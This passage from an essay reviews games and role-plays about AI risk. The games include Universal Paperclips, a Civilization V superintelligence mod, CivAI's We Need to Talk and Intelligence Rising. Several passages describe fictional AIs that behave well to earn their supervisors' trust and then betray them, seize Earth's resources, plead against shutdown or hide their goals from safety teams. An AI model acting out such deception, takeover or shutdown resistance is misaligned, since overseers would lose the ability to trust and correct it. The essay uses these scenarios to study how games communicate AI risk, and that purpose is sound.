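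The story makes these ordinary rules uncomfortable. Questioning a character for clues is normal in most games, but here the player is mining a dead woman's memories to finish a job. Using the generator too often hurts her, and her speech starts to fill with fragments of other texts. The player can steady her with affirming remarks, which may also earn more uses of the generator. If the player chooses too many patronising ones, she brings it up, and a player who has been complimenting her to get more pictures has to think about that motive.

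The team reports that players in early playtests were immediately uncomfortable with this arrangement. That fits the theory, but the paper gives no numbers, and it was published before the team had built the final phase, in which the player chooses how to remember the woman. The team also rejects the idea that playtests could verify its approach, since it sees the meaning of an artwork as open to negotiation. It accepts that players who don't know the subject may not realise that the Sea stands for big data. The claim that the parts must work together is therefore plausible but untested design advice. To test it, one group could play the full game while another played a version with the same keyword puzzle but no dead woman.

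Carnegie Mellon University's *AI or Nay-I?* depends much less on its story. The player, as minister of technology, learns how face identification and public surveillance work before ruling on them. The makers want to demystify AI and give the public a more informed view of it. A well-informed player could still approve both systems, so players' decisions don't show whether the game has worked. A researcher would have to test their understanding, for instance by asking how a face identification system can go wrong. The abstract of the university's paper on the game, subtitled *Making Moral Complexity More Accessible*, states the game's aim but reports no results from players.

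### Putting a real AI in the game

*Sea of Paint* imitates an image generator using hand-drawn pictures and a small language model that matches them to the player's words. The team avoided commercial generators partly because they are hard to control and partly because companies trained them on people's work without consent. The team argues that a game can show how an AI behaves without running that AI. Other makers instead put a live model in front of the player.

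In *AI Judgment Day*, another student project, a rogue AI called Sydney has taken over the world and is deciding whom to spare. Each player has two minutes to type an argument for being spared, while a GPT model plays Sydney and scores the answers. Mechanics of Magic's write-up, *AI Judgment Day*, explains the time limit. In the first version, players could talk for as long as they liked, which was slow and dull. The student then tried a longer story about a rebellion against a company that makes brain implants, but the model kept offering trivial options. The two-minute limit made the game something of a typing race, and players preferred it.

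The student tested the game on about ten people. The first summarised her life, failed to impress Sydney, and then claimed to have whichever jobs sounded most virtuous. In response, the student told the model to penalise excessive lying. The second player tried to start a moral debate and got long speeches back, so the student made Sydney more concise. The third discovered that Sydney understood other languages and seemed to give higher scores for answers in some of them, such as Italian. Players with a background in the humanities felt that Sydney judged them unfairly, because it seemed to prefer engineers whose work directly benefited society.

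The unfairness may be the most instructive thing about the game, though the student didn't plan it. The takeover is fictional, but a real model was scoring real players, apparently by standards that nobody had chosen and that the players couldn't challenge. Job applicants rejected by software are in much the same position, so players who felt wronged by Sydney had experienced a small, harmless version of an existing problem.

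Some critics think stories about takeovers draw attention away from existing problems with AI. Weaver introduces *Wanda the AI assistant from the dark side*, an interview with *A Week With Wanda* creator Joe Derry Hall, by complaining that people find tales of a world overrun by AI more exciting than the biased algorithms already around them. A classmate who reviewed *AI Judgment Day* shared this reservation and called racial and disability bias more pressing. The classmate gave the game three out of five for making them care about its topic, and said almost any other game with this premise would have got one. They were won over by the challenge, which isn't the same as being persuaded that a takeover could happen.

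After playing, some people asked whether the scenario could really happen, and one said they had never questioned what they were doing with their life so much. The student took these reactions as signs of reflection, which seems fair. But players who ask whether a takeover is possible need an answer, and the game doesn't include one.

The University of Calgary's *Entanglements* also uses a live model, in a gentler setting. The game features a social media app called O.R.A.C.L.E., made by a fictional company, Olympus Software. The app says it has learned from the player's past activity and will suggest replies to friends, so that social life becomes "as seamless and stress-free as possible". Because the app is so useful, the player may take a while to ask why it cares about the friends' problems. The game's text credits OpenAI's models and names Ask Delphi, an online system that gives moral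 verdicts on situations people type in, as a partial inspiration.

Kathryn Blair, one of the game's two writers, made it as part of her doctoral research and built a study into it. At the end, players can share information about how they played or volunteer for an interview. This could produce much richer evidence than a class playtest, because Blair can compare what people say with what they did. The study would still miss everyone who quit before the end, and people who volunteer to talk about algorithms are probably more interested in them than most players are. Blair doesn't seem to have published findings from the interviews or figures on how many people have played.

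### We Need to Talk

The most ambitious of these games is *We Need to Talk: The AI Voice Game*, made by CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI systems to the public and to officials. CivAI (2025) announced the game in August 2025, after six months of development. The player speaks aloud to an AI character, which answers in real time, and must persuade the character to change its mind to finish an episode. The voices laugh, cry, whisper and yell, and the start page warns that some players may find this unsettling.

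CivAI's *We Need to Talk* now has 16 episodes in three storylines. *Heart to Heart* features painful personal conversations, such as one with an estranged father, and *Through the Looking Glass* features strange encounters from the near future. The six episodes of *The Orion Project* are about a takeover. They begin with a comic reversal in which the player has to convince a character called noCAPTCHA that they are human. A company called BrainAI then creates Orion, an AI smarter than people. The player urges Patrick, a researcher, to tell his boss about Orion's sudden jump in intelligence. In the next episode, the player decides to shut Orion down but feels guilty and wants its permission first. Later, the player tries to persuade the chief executive, Eric, to pause development.

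CivAI wants players to come away believing that AI is already far more advanced than they thought, and that developing it safely will be hard because many people in companies and governments would have to make difficult decisions well. Co-founder Lucas Hansen told Speech Technology, in *CivAI Launches AI Voice Game to Demonstrate the Future of AI*, that the aim was to overcome people's indifference. He thinks ChatGPT can be so stupid that people miss how much is changing.

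The game supports these beliefs in very different ways. It can demonstrate what AI can do now, because the player is talking to it. Someone who thinks AI can only sound like a polite butler will find out otherwise within a minute, without having to take CivAI's word for it. Describing its work in general, CivAI calls this kind of evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand", which is a reasonable claim about the AI's voice.

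Orion's behaviour, however, is fiction. When Orion cries and argues against its own shutdown, the player learns that a current model can act the part of an AI that wants to stay on. The scene is not evidence that a future AI would want this, or that the model feels anything. In its article on why it made the game, CivAI says it made the AI behave as if it had goals, to give people a sense of what dealing with such systems might be like. It also calls the Orion story one possible future. But because the player encounters the convincing voice and the invented plot together, a frightened player may come to believe that today's AI has desires and feelings. A player who knows that a developer told the model what to say may make the opposite mistake and dismiss the warning about the future as well.

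The rules also fit the second belief poorly. CivAI explains that Eric has strong reasons not to pause. He doesn't want to upset his board or fall behind competitors, and he wants to be in charge of what he sees as humanity's greatest achievement. Yet the player wins by finding the right words. A player who succeeds might decide that AI companies mainly need persuading, although a real chief executive who had been persuaded would still have the same board and competitors. A player who fails is more likely to learn what CivAI intended, but may also conclude that the model was just stubborn.

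CivAI has not published how many people have played the game or what they believed afterwards. It says it has given more than 100 briefings and that national newspapers and television have covered its work, but this shows the organisation's reach, not the game's. The software could probably count how many players reach the shutdown episode and how many go through with the shutdown. To learn whether the conversation with Orion changed players' minds about AI, CivAI would have to ask them separately about the voice they heard and the future it described.

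## Games in which the player builds or becomes a superintelligent AI

In *We Need to Talk*, the player can only plead with the people and systems that will decide the future, but other games give the player more direct control. In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player is an AI that becomes superintelligent, meaning it outperforms the best human experts at almost any mental task. In *Superintelligence*, the 2018 modification ("mod") of *Civilization V*, the player leads a country that can build a superintelligent AI. In *The Choice Before Us* (2025), the player runs an AI laboratory. These games have little dialogue and convey most of their argument through rules and numbers, so a player who skips the text can still follow much of it.

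### From one paperclip to all the matter in the universe

*Universal Paperclips* starts with a counter at zero and a button labelled "Make Paperclip". Each click uses an inch of wire and adds one clip. The player sells the clips, lowering the price if sales are slow, and spends the money on more wire. Frank Lantz, then head of New York University's Game Center, built it as an incremental game, a genre in which players use what they accumulate to accumulate it faster. In *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, Schmalzer (2019) compares the opening to *Lemonade Stand*, a 1979 computer game about a child's lemonade business, and thinks the resemblance lulls players into trusting what they see.

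Machines soon do the clicking. After 2,000 clips, a new panel appears with the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled". The player is evidently a computer program, and its human supervisors control its computing power by granting it points of trust. The player uses each point to add either a processor, which makes the program think faster, or memory, which allows larger projects.

The supervisors grant trust whenever production passes a milestone, but the milestones get further apart. The fan-made Universal Paperclips Wiki lists 55,000, 89,000, 144,000 and 233,000 clips, each the sum of the two before it. A player can gain trust sooner by solving human problems. Curing cancer earns 10 points, world peace 12, a solution to global warming 15 and a cure for male baldness 20. Later, the player can also give the supervisors money. Each gift brings one point. The first costs $500,000,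 and the price doubles each time. A player with 90 points would need ten gifts to reach 100, at a total cost of $511.5 million.

The player first builds the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". They do nothing until the player releases them, which requires 100 points. The screen then flashes and shows a message that all of Earth's resources are available for making clips. Money and trust no longer matter. Some drones gather the Earth's matter, about six octillion grams (a 6 followed by 27 zeros), others turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips.

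When the Earth's matter runs out, the player launches probes that copy themselves and spread through space. Some of them undergo "value drift", turning against the mission and attacking the other probes. Once the player has used up all the matter in the universe, the leader of the drifters offers exile to a new universe, where the player can start again. A player who refuses dismantles the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own processors and memory for the last scraps of wire. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, the universe holds enough matter for thirty septendecillion clips, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

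### Why the goal seems reasonable throughout

Lantz took the idea from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI has this goal because its programmers made a mistake, not because it is malicious, and it resists any attempt to change it. Players of the game are intelligent too, and they keep making paperclips, which weakens the objection that something so intelligent would notice how stupid its goal was. Lantz describes them as "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal", although they have no reason outside the game to care about it.

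The game never makes the player choose openly between paperclips and people. A shortage of wire, customers or computing power is always holding up production, and each purchase relieves it. Releasing the drones is one more purchase. The screen shows only what is useful for making clips, so, as Schmalzer points out, humanity appears as a percentage labelled "Public Demand". The player cures cancer and takes over the world without seeing what happens to anyone. Schmalzer also compares the steadily rising numbers to slot machines, whose players describe a trance in which they seem to merge with the machine.

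The trust points show how an AI with a harmful goal could look helpful for a long time. The player cures diseases to earn trust, and stops once this no longer helps. Lantz explains in PCGamesInsider's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that he planned from the start for the AI to prove its loyalty to its keepers and then "instantly throw all of it under the bus". Cotra's imagined AI, Alex, likewise pleases its reviewers as long as it depends on them.

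Later, the player faces the same problem as the supervisors. Probes work better with more trust and independence, but more of them then drift from the goal of making paperclips, so even an AI with that as its only goal can't be sure that its copies will share it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, praised the game for helping people understand a mind that is "very, very, very not human". He also thought a superintelligent AI would probably hold its drones back until it could win without a long fight, as the AI in the game does.

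Still, the player's obedience is limited evidence about AI. People pursue pointless goals in games because it's fun and nobody gets hurt, and they can quit when they get bored. Their behaviour supports the claim that intelligence and pointless goals can go together. It doesn't show that a company would ever build an AI with such a goal, or that its engineers would fail to catch the mistake in testing, because *Universal Paperclips* begins after the programmers have made that mistake.

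Lantz calls the game "playable philosophy" and says he wasn't trying to convey a specific message. One critic read it as a portrait of capitalism, a system that nobody controls and that consumes the planet for profit. Vice describes a player who got choked up as the last of the universe disappeared and asked a friend to hold his hand. Two million people have played the game, but nobody seems to have surveyed players about what they now think of AI.

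Enjoyment can also undermine a game's message, as it did with Ian Bogost's *Cow Clicker* (2010), one of Lantz's inspirations. Bogost wanted to show how Facebook games exploit their players, so he made a game in which people click on a cow and then wait six hours to click again. More than 50,000 people played it in the first few months, and Schmalzer reports that many simply enjoyed it. When Lantz told Bogost how to make it more fun, Bogost had to explain that he hadn't meant it to be fun.

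### One risk counter for the whole world

*Universal Paperclips* leaves out the companies and governments that might race to build a superintelligence, but the *Superintelligence* mod is about that race. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released the mod to let players experience what it calls the "complex tensions and difficult decisions" on the way to superintelligent AI. Shai Shapira developed it, and Shahar Avin managed the project.

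In the standard version of *Civilization V*, countries compete from ancient times into the future, and a player can win by launching a spaceship. The Superintelligence mod replaces the spaceship with a race to collect AI research points. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* lists "Machine Learning" and "Orthogonality Thesis" among the technologies players can research to unlock new buildings.

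Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* explains how AI risk builds up in the game. Every AI research centre, whoever owns it, adds to a single counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter down, but the technology for them comes long after the technology for research. A country can also develop military AI, which strengthens its army but adds a lot of risk. Players can also negotiate AI treaties with other civilizations, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide.

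Suppose, with invented rates, that each research centre adds one point per turn and that five countries have four centres each. The counter rises by 20 points a turn and reaches 800 in 40 turns. If the player closes all four of their own centres, it rises by 16 points a turn and reaches 800 in 50 turns, which gives everyone ten more turns. If all five countries close half their centres, it takes 80 turns, so a treaty gains much more time than one country's restraint. But research also slows by half, and by turn 80 the countries have done no more of it than they would have done by turn 40. The delay helps only if they use it to develop safety centres.

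This is a good argument to build into a game's rules, but the reviewer hardly encountered it while playing. By the time the new technologies appeared, the reviewer's country was so far ahead that the reviewer wasn't tempted to build military AI or too many research centres, and only had to wait for the safety centres. The reviewer partly blamed the difficulty setting, and partly *Civilization* itself, because the leading player has often effectively won well before the game ends. PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod* repeats the makers' advice to start in the modern era, which saves time but doesn't guarantee a close race.

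The reviewer found the mod realistic in having a long gap between research and safety technology, and in letting the first country to finish win everything. The main complaint was that the player can see exactly how close the catastrophe is. In reality nobody knows, which the reviewer considered the best reason to start safety work early. The mod also does little to explain why a superintelligence might be dangerous, leaving that to the game's built-in encyclopedia, which the reviewer discovered only after finishing. The reviewer concluded that the mod works neither as entertainment nor as education, but loved the idea and thought the right changes could make it a powerful teaching tool.

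This critic was sympathetic and already considered superintelligence one of the greatest threats to humanity. Others disliked the premise. Mike Cook, who created an AI that designs games, thought the mod felt "more like a branding activity for the lab" than an attempt to inform the public. A critic quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics*, on the discussion site MetaFilter, objected that the rogue AI always arrives unless players prevent it, rather than only having a chance of arriving. The critic worried that players would take this more seriously because academics had endorsed it, and suspected that CSER had modelled the safety labs on itself.

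CSER could hide the counter and set the limit at random, say between 400 and 1,200 points, so that players would have to act without knowing how long they had. The reviewer admits that a long game with a sudden ending might not be much fun. The change also wouldn't satisfy the MetaFilter critic, because the rogue AI would still come every time. To make it only a possibility, CSER would need some games in which superintelligence is safe whatever anyone does. A player who took no precautions in one of those games might conclude that the warnings were nonsense.

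Avin told MIT Technology Review that the team also wanted to test its own understanding of the risk and see how players responded. The reviewer's dull victory is quite informative for that purpose. It suggests that a country with a big enough lead has time to be careful. That is a real argument about AI races, and a player could use it to justify racing for the lead.

### A laboratory with a rival and an unreliable interface

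*The Choice Before Us* is an incremental game about the AI race. Its maker, who goes by Nick, announced it on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. He hoped people would share it with friends and relatives who had heard of AI alignment but didn't see why it mattered.

The player runs a small AI laboratory, and a rival appears as it grows. The rival steals the laboratory's resources if the player builds too slowly, but everyone loses if the player builds too fast without working on alignment. Late in the game, an AI safety framework becomes possible, and the player's actions can support or oppose it. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and have to shut down. But by then the world depends on the player's medicines, new materials and climate technology, so there is still pressure to keep building.

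The game focuses on winning with "Tool AI", which Nick describes as limited in scope and designed to help humans, not replace them. The idea comes from *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre argues for preventing the development of human-level AI and superintelligence while keeping the benefits of safer AI. One early player enjoyed realising that they had been unlocking the A, the G and the I of AGI separately. The letters probably stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, which Aguirre considers most dangerous in combination.

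The rules clearly favor coordination, because a laboratory that slows down alone loses to its rival, so both need a rule that binds them. But the framework works because Nick decided that a rival who cheats will probably get caught. If the rival could cheat undetected for years, an otherwise similar game would be an argument against signing. A central question about any such agreement is whether inspectors could catch a real laboratory training a dangerous model in secret.

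As the AI becomes more powerful, the interface may start to misbehave. Nick wanted misaligned AI "to feel real and a little unsettling, not abstract". A misbehaving interface suits a game because the buttons and figures on the screen are the player's only means of control. In *Universal Paperclips*, by contrast, the player plays as the AI and loses control only of distant probes.

The drawback of an interface that visibly misbehaves is that it warns the player. Alex, in Cotra's story, is dangerous because everything looks fine. In a more faithful version, the screen would show steady progress until it was too late, but players would probably feel cheated, and some would assume they had hit a bug.

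The first comments on LessWrong were friendly. One reader had wanted someone to make a more realistic *Universal Paperclips*, but was confused in the first minute and disliked how slowly the text appeared, as some players of *Malapert* had. These commenters already read a forum about AI risk, while Nick's intended players are friends and relatives who don't.

### The contests behind such games

Nick made the game after seeing a contest that the Future of Life Institute launched in September 2025. The *Creative Contest* offered more than $100,000 for digital work that would spread the ideas in the essay Keep The Future Human and motivate people to act on them. The planned prizes were five of $10,000, ten of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500. The organisers' suggestions included a tycoon-style game about how society handles superintelligence. Entries were supposed to take no more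 than 20 minutes to enjoy, which is short for a game whose meaning emerges as the numbers grow.

Aguirre and his colleagues were the judges, and their first criterion was how well an entry engaged with the essay. This encouraged entrants to illustrate the essay's proposals rather than test them. A game whose rules showed Tool AI failing would presumably have been less likely to win. The institute planned to announce the results in mid-December 2025, but there seems to be no public evidence that *The Choice Before Us* won anything, and Nick doesn't mention a prize in his announcement.

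The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* contest (2024) asked entrants to explain to people new to the idea what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The institute's earlier worldbuilding contest, which drew 144 teams, had asked for hopeful futures because the institute considered media depictions "overwhelmingly dystopian".

The contest received more than 180 entries, and nine judges awarded $70,000 in prizes. The $20,000 grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film about television writers who have to make a superintelligence their next villain. The five $10,000 prizes went to two videos, a set of imaginary magazine covers, a multimedia story and a graphic novel. Two games were among the seven honourable mentions, which received no prize money.

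One of them, *Ctrl+Cmd*, casts the player as a technology executive who must develop an AI and manage its effects on society. One judge found it time-consuming and unsuitable for people who don't play games. Another enjoyed it but was "left confused about the causal relationship between risks and harms", because almost every technical advance seemed to lower the score for benefit to humanity. The institute chose its judges for their expertise in AI risk or in explaining it. If one of them couldn't tell why the score was falling, a newcomer might conclude that all technology is harmful.

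The other was *This Is Not A Game*, a quiz about the myths, hopes and risks of superintelligence. A judge liked its retro style but wanted more explanation after each correct answer. It avoids the confusion of *Ctrl+Cmd* by using little of what a game can do, and its content could have gone on a web page.

### Learning from rules that somebody invented

A player who lets the mod's counter reach 800 sees humanity destroyed and may come away a little more convinced that this could happen, though the loss only shows where the designers set the limit. Treating it as evidence about real AI is what Yudkowsky calls generalizing from fictional evidence. The makers of a story or game choose what happens in it, for reasons that may include what they believe, what they fear and what is exciting, so the outcome can't show how likely the same thing is in the real world. Losing five times is no more evidence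 than losing once, because the same rules produced all five defeats.

Nick knows that his game isn't a simulation, and says he made compromises to keep it fun. He also says that in fiction the good guys win because they are the good guys, and that he wanted his game to feel less forgiving, as reality is. Harshness in a game is as much the author's choice as a happy ending is, though it can seem more honest.

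Defenders of these games can fairly reply that a game can show a mechanism without proving it likely. If everyone's research adds to one shared risk, a country that stops alone achieves little, whether the limit is 800 points or 8 million. A player who understands this can then ask whether real AI risk is shared in that way. *Universal Paperclips* similarly shows that an AI that needs its supervisors' trust has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs them. That is true for many goals besides making paperclips, although we can't infer from this whether anyone will build such an AI.

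The reply works only for players who can separate what follows from the rules from what the designer simply decided. The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer, who knew Bostrom's arguments, could do this and sorted the mod's realistic parts from its unrealistic ones. A relative who has never thought about alignment has no way of knowing that acting alone is weak because of the shared counter, while the failure of Nick's cheating rival is an assumption. The people these games are most meant to reach are therefore the most likely to take everything in them as information.

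Designers could add a settings page that lets players change the game's assumptions by moving the limit, making cheating harder to detect or removing the rogue AI. Players could then see which conclusions still held. The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* has human facilitators, who can respond when a player doubts that something would happen.

### The people under the system

All of these games show the future from the position of someone very powerful. *Universal Paperclips* does this deliberately. People disappear from the screen because the AI has no further use for them, and a player who wonders what happened to them has noticed something important about the AI. The mod and *The Choice Before Us* have no such reason for leaving out everyone else's perspective. The mod's player governs a country and allocates its resources. In Nick's description, the public needs the laboratory's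 inventions, but the player makes the decisions.

This may affect whom players sympathise with, as it did when Bogost's students felt sorry for the head of the hamburger company. Someone who spends an evening trying to keep a laboratory ahead of its rival could easily come away thinking that real laboratories deserve more patience. Players are also unlikely to ask who gave the laboratory the right to take these risks, since they have that right from the start of the game.

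*2050* follows a graduate living on a basic income, and *Sea of Paint* follows a data worker whose memories have become material for a machine. Players of both games see what it is like to live with other people's decisions about AI, but not why the people running a laboratory might feel unable to slow down even if they wanted to. A designer could show both sides by having the player set a laboratory's policy and then spend a day as someone affected by it.

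## Intelligence Rising, a role-play about the race to advanced AI

In *Intelligence Rising*, a person decides what happens next, and players can question those decisions. Players of *The Choice Before Us* have no one to argue with if, for example, they doubt that a cheating rival would get caught. Usually about ten people take part in *Intelligence Rising*, spending four or five hours acting as the governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. Shahar Avin, who managed the *Civilization V* mod, developed the game with Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and others, after identifying role-play as an important way to explore the future of AI.

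*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game as a way to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI (an existential risk threatens humanity's survival or long-term future). These purposes partly conflict. Designers exploring futures hope to learn something from the players, but to raise awareness they start with a lesson they want players to learn. If they build the danger into the rules, it will turn up in the players' stories and may then be mistaken for a discovery.

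### One turn of the game

Most games have four teams: the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn covers about two years. The facilitator describes the state of the world, and the teams negotiate. Each team then commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator works out the consequences of all the moves at once.

A team can take two policy actions of almost any kind per turn, such as a treaty, a naval blockade or a recruitment drive. It also divides its AI researchers among projects on a chart where earlier technologies unlock later ones. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version in which a team rolls one die for each unit of research talent it puts on a project. Under a hypothetical rule that a project succeeds if any die shows a six, three units would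 give it a 42 percent chance and six units 67 percent, so a team has good reason to poach its rival's researchers.

Here is an invented example of a turn. Alphabet publicly founds a safety institute with Tencent, but secretly puts most of its researchers on a more powerful system. China proposes a treaty and secretly tries to break into Alphabet's network. The US team has an election coming and spends both its actions on unemployment. The facilitator compares China's score for cyber power with Alphabet's, rolls the dice, and privately tells the Chinese players what their hackers found. Everyone then hears the public news, including a drop in global stability. China starts the next turn knowing about Alphabet's secret project, which the US government may not know about.

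A team can win by gaining a big enough lead in military, diplomatic, cyber or economic power. It can also win by safely deploying "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Everyone loses if global stability runs out or if anyone deploys such an AI without adequate safety measures. Safety research improves the odds of a safe deployment, but the facilitator usually decides the outcome with a final roll.

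### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The rest were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student societies and four AI companies. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

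The evidence comes from the three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who filled in a form recording what happened in 17 of the 43 games. For the study, a fourth author, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. Each then separately listed answers to three questions, and the facilitators sorted the answers into clusters, which produced 12 recurring patterns in how the games went.

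In most games, companies race. They tell governments that safety is important but neglect it themselves until late in the game. Governments mostly respond to problems that have already appeared, and some are still working on misinformation while a company pursues transformative AI. Spying is very common, and players often discover near the end that someone has stolen the AI secrets they spent the whole game developing. In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Players rarely agree to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When they do, the facilitator may privately ask each party whether it will comply, and usually at least one defects.

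More than one team often reaches transformative AI on the last turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and one failure ruins the ending for everybody. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe (again an invented figure), the chance that all were safe would be 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three. Therefore, a team that joins the race because it trusts itself more than its rivals adds to the danger, unless its entry makes another team stop.

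No team ever delayed deploying a finished transformative AI system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many of the players already knew about the risks. Some games did include a pause in development before the last turn, which often averted a catastrophe.

### How far to trust the patterns

The players were well informed, so ignorance doesn't explain why none of them waited. But they were playing other people, and the facilitators had asked them to do so realistically. A player who believes a real chief executive would deploy will deploy in the game, even if they would never do it themselves. The final roll is also the climax of a long afternoon, and a bad result harms nobody. The result is decent evidence that well-informed people expect companies to deploy under pressure, but weaker evidence that companies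 will do so.

Some research supports using role-play to predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were very bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups who acted out the parties and responded to one another did much better. The method probably depends on players having a fair idea of whom they are playing. In *Intelligence Rising*, the mostly American and European players were less comfortable playing China, and even US citizens struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The facilitators report that China tends to take safety more seriously than the companies do, but this may reflect what Western players imagine about China.

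Other patterns come partly from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it isn't surprising that governments fall behind. They also made AI advance faster than they themselves expected, to get players to consider that it might. (By 2024, they found to their chagrin that the sped-up version had been the more accurate one.)

The three facilitators who wrote the study had also helped design the game and decided what happened in it. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. An analysis of recorded games by people who had no part in making them would be much more convincing.

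### Did anyone change their mind?

The facilitators think that players can change their beliefs a great deal. They believe many players came to see radical change from AI as a real possibility, became humbler about their own plans and better understood why other actors behave as they do. These are their impressions from talking to players during and immediately after games. Understanding an AI company's position could also make players more forgiving of it, as Bogost's students were of the head of the hamburger company.

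Players' conversations also shifted during games, from privacy, disinformation and bias in the early turns to catastrophe in the later ones. But the more dangerous technologies only become available later, so players would have talked about them more even if nobody's opinion had changed.

In 2020, Avin and colleagues reported that most players wanted to play again, which measures enjoyment. The 2025 study announced separate research using surveys and interviews with participants, but no results seem to have appeared. Even a good survey might find little change, because so many players were already concerned about AI. People less likely to start out concerned, such as tax officials or farmers, would be a better test.

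The best-documented changes of mind are the facilitators' own. They say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if Western states kept their autonomy. The second view is an unusual message for an awareness campaign. But the facilitators work on AI for a living and ran up to 20 games each, and ChatGPT came out halfway through, so we can learn little from their experience about how a single game affects a player.

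### An afternoon in Amsterdam

A team at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences did survey its players. On 3 December 2024, it ran *Age of Intelligence*, a "megagame", which mixes role-play and board game for a large group. About thirty students, staff and other professionals took part. Some played nations, which needed their citizens' trust, and others played companies, which wanted to sell AI. There were also journalists and an activist. Facilitators called control players sat with the nations and companies, judged each plan and rolled dice for the outcome.

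In *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, Palha, Bouwer and colleagues give the example of a nation with rising healthcare costs. A company offers to monitor patients remotely with AI and must explain to a control player how it will protect their data and what happens if the readings are wrong. Halfway through such a plan, the game master might announce a check on the use of personal data. In another round, a cyberattack grounded all air traffic, so teams could no longer send representatives across the room. These are mainly dangers from the ordinary use of AI, whereas *Intelligence Rising* leads up to systems that could cause a catastrophe.

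Of the 28 people who answered the questionnaire, 11 said they had learned something about AI and ethics, ten a little, seven nothing, and none a lot. Only six felt that after the game they could explain and justify ways to reduce the risks, while 13 disagreed and nine said they could already do so. The game may have been better at raising problems than at teaching players what to do about them. Some of the 28 had been control players, though, and all judged their own learning, with no test beforehand and no follow-up.

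In an interview reported in Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence*, the makers' account of the day, one player suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to achieve. This remark may be worth more than the ratings because the player noticed this while playing, though a lecture could have made the same point. It is not known whether they remembered it a month later or recognised it at work.

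### Giving the AI a player

In *Intelligence Rising*, nobody plays the AI. A dice roll decides whether it is safe, so players can learn that racing is dangerous without learning why an AI might turn against its makers. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, addresses this in its tabletop exercise by letting players take the role of the AIs. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an advertisement for a session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the other roles as the US government, China, the press and public, and a leading AI company with its own safety team. Play starts in January 2028, when the company has an AI that can work like a remote employee. Each half-hour turn covers one to three months, and a facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else.

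In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes being assigned to play the AI. He first rolled dice to help determine whether the AI's goals matched its makers'. The AI then grew more capable each round, including at training its successors. A player in this role can act out something like Cotra's story of Alex, an AI that is useful to its company while hiding its goals. The other players have to decide how far to trust an AI that can reply to them, as the safety team in a real laboratory might.

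The exercise is limited because Adler, as he points out, is not a superintelligence, and his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. Players who outwit him might conclude that they could outwit a real superintelligence. They also know that someone at the table may be scheming against them, so they are likely to be more suspicious than a busy company would be. As with *Intelligence Rising*, an account by someone who found the exercise memorable can't show what most players took from it.

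### The closing discussion, and how few people get one

*Intelligence Rising* ends with a debriefing. The facilitator reveals all the secrets, and the players assess how well they pursued their roles' goals, say what surprised them and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues want the debriefing to expose the facilitator's own biases and help players absorb what they learned. They also tell players in every debriefing that the game speeds up technological progress.

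This helps players interpret what happened, which the browser games leave them to do alone. Someone whose company lost the race may blame bad luck until they hear that China had been reading their research for six years. Someone who concludes that the lesson is to race faster can say so, and another player can object. Bogost found out how his students had interpreted the hamburger game because he was teaching them, but most designers never hear what lesson a player drew.

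A debriefing also makes it harder to know what persuaded the players. They spend an afternoon with an expert who is worried about AI and who then leads the discussion of what the game meant. If they leave more concerned, an hour's talk with the same expert might have had as much effect. Researchers could test this by giving some groups only the game and others only the discussion.

*Intelligence Rising* has reached far fewer people than *Universal Paperclips*, which two million have played. At 8 to 12 players each, the 38 games outside conferences would have reached roughly 300 to 450 people in four years, and the conference games another 100 to 300. Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI*, that the team had spent a lot of time trying to make a much shorter version and "it just doesn't work". Online games save travel, but players get distracted by email. Of the 28 Amsterdam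 players, 16 were unsure whether they would use megagames in their own teaching or work and six said no, often because of the time and the number of people needed.

A few hundred players could still matter if they were decision-makers, and CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page describes the game as a way for such people to test their assumptions. Gruetzemacher told Axios he would like to run it for members of the Trump administration. But the published list of 43 games has no category for governments, though three games are listed under "other". Most players seem to have been people who had already sought out the subject, or whose course or employer had.

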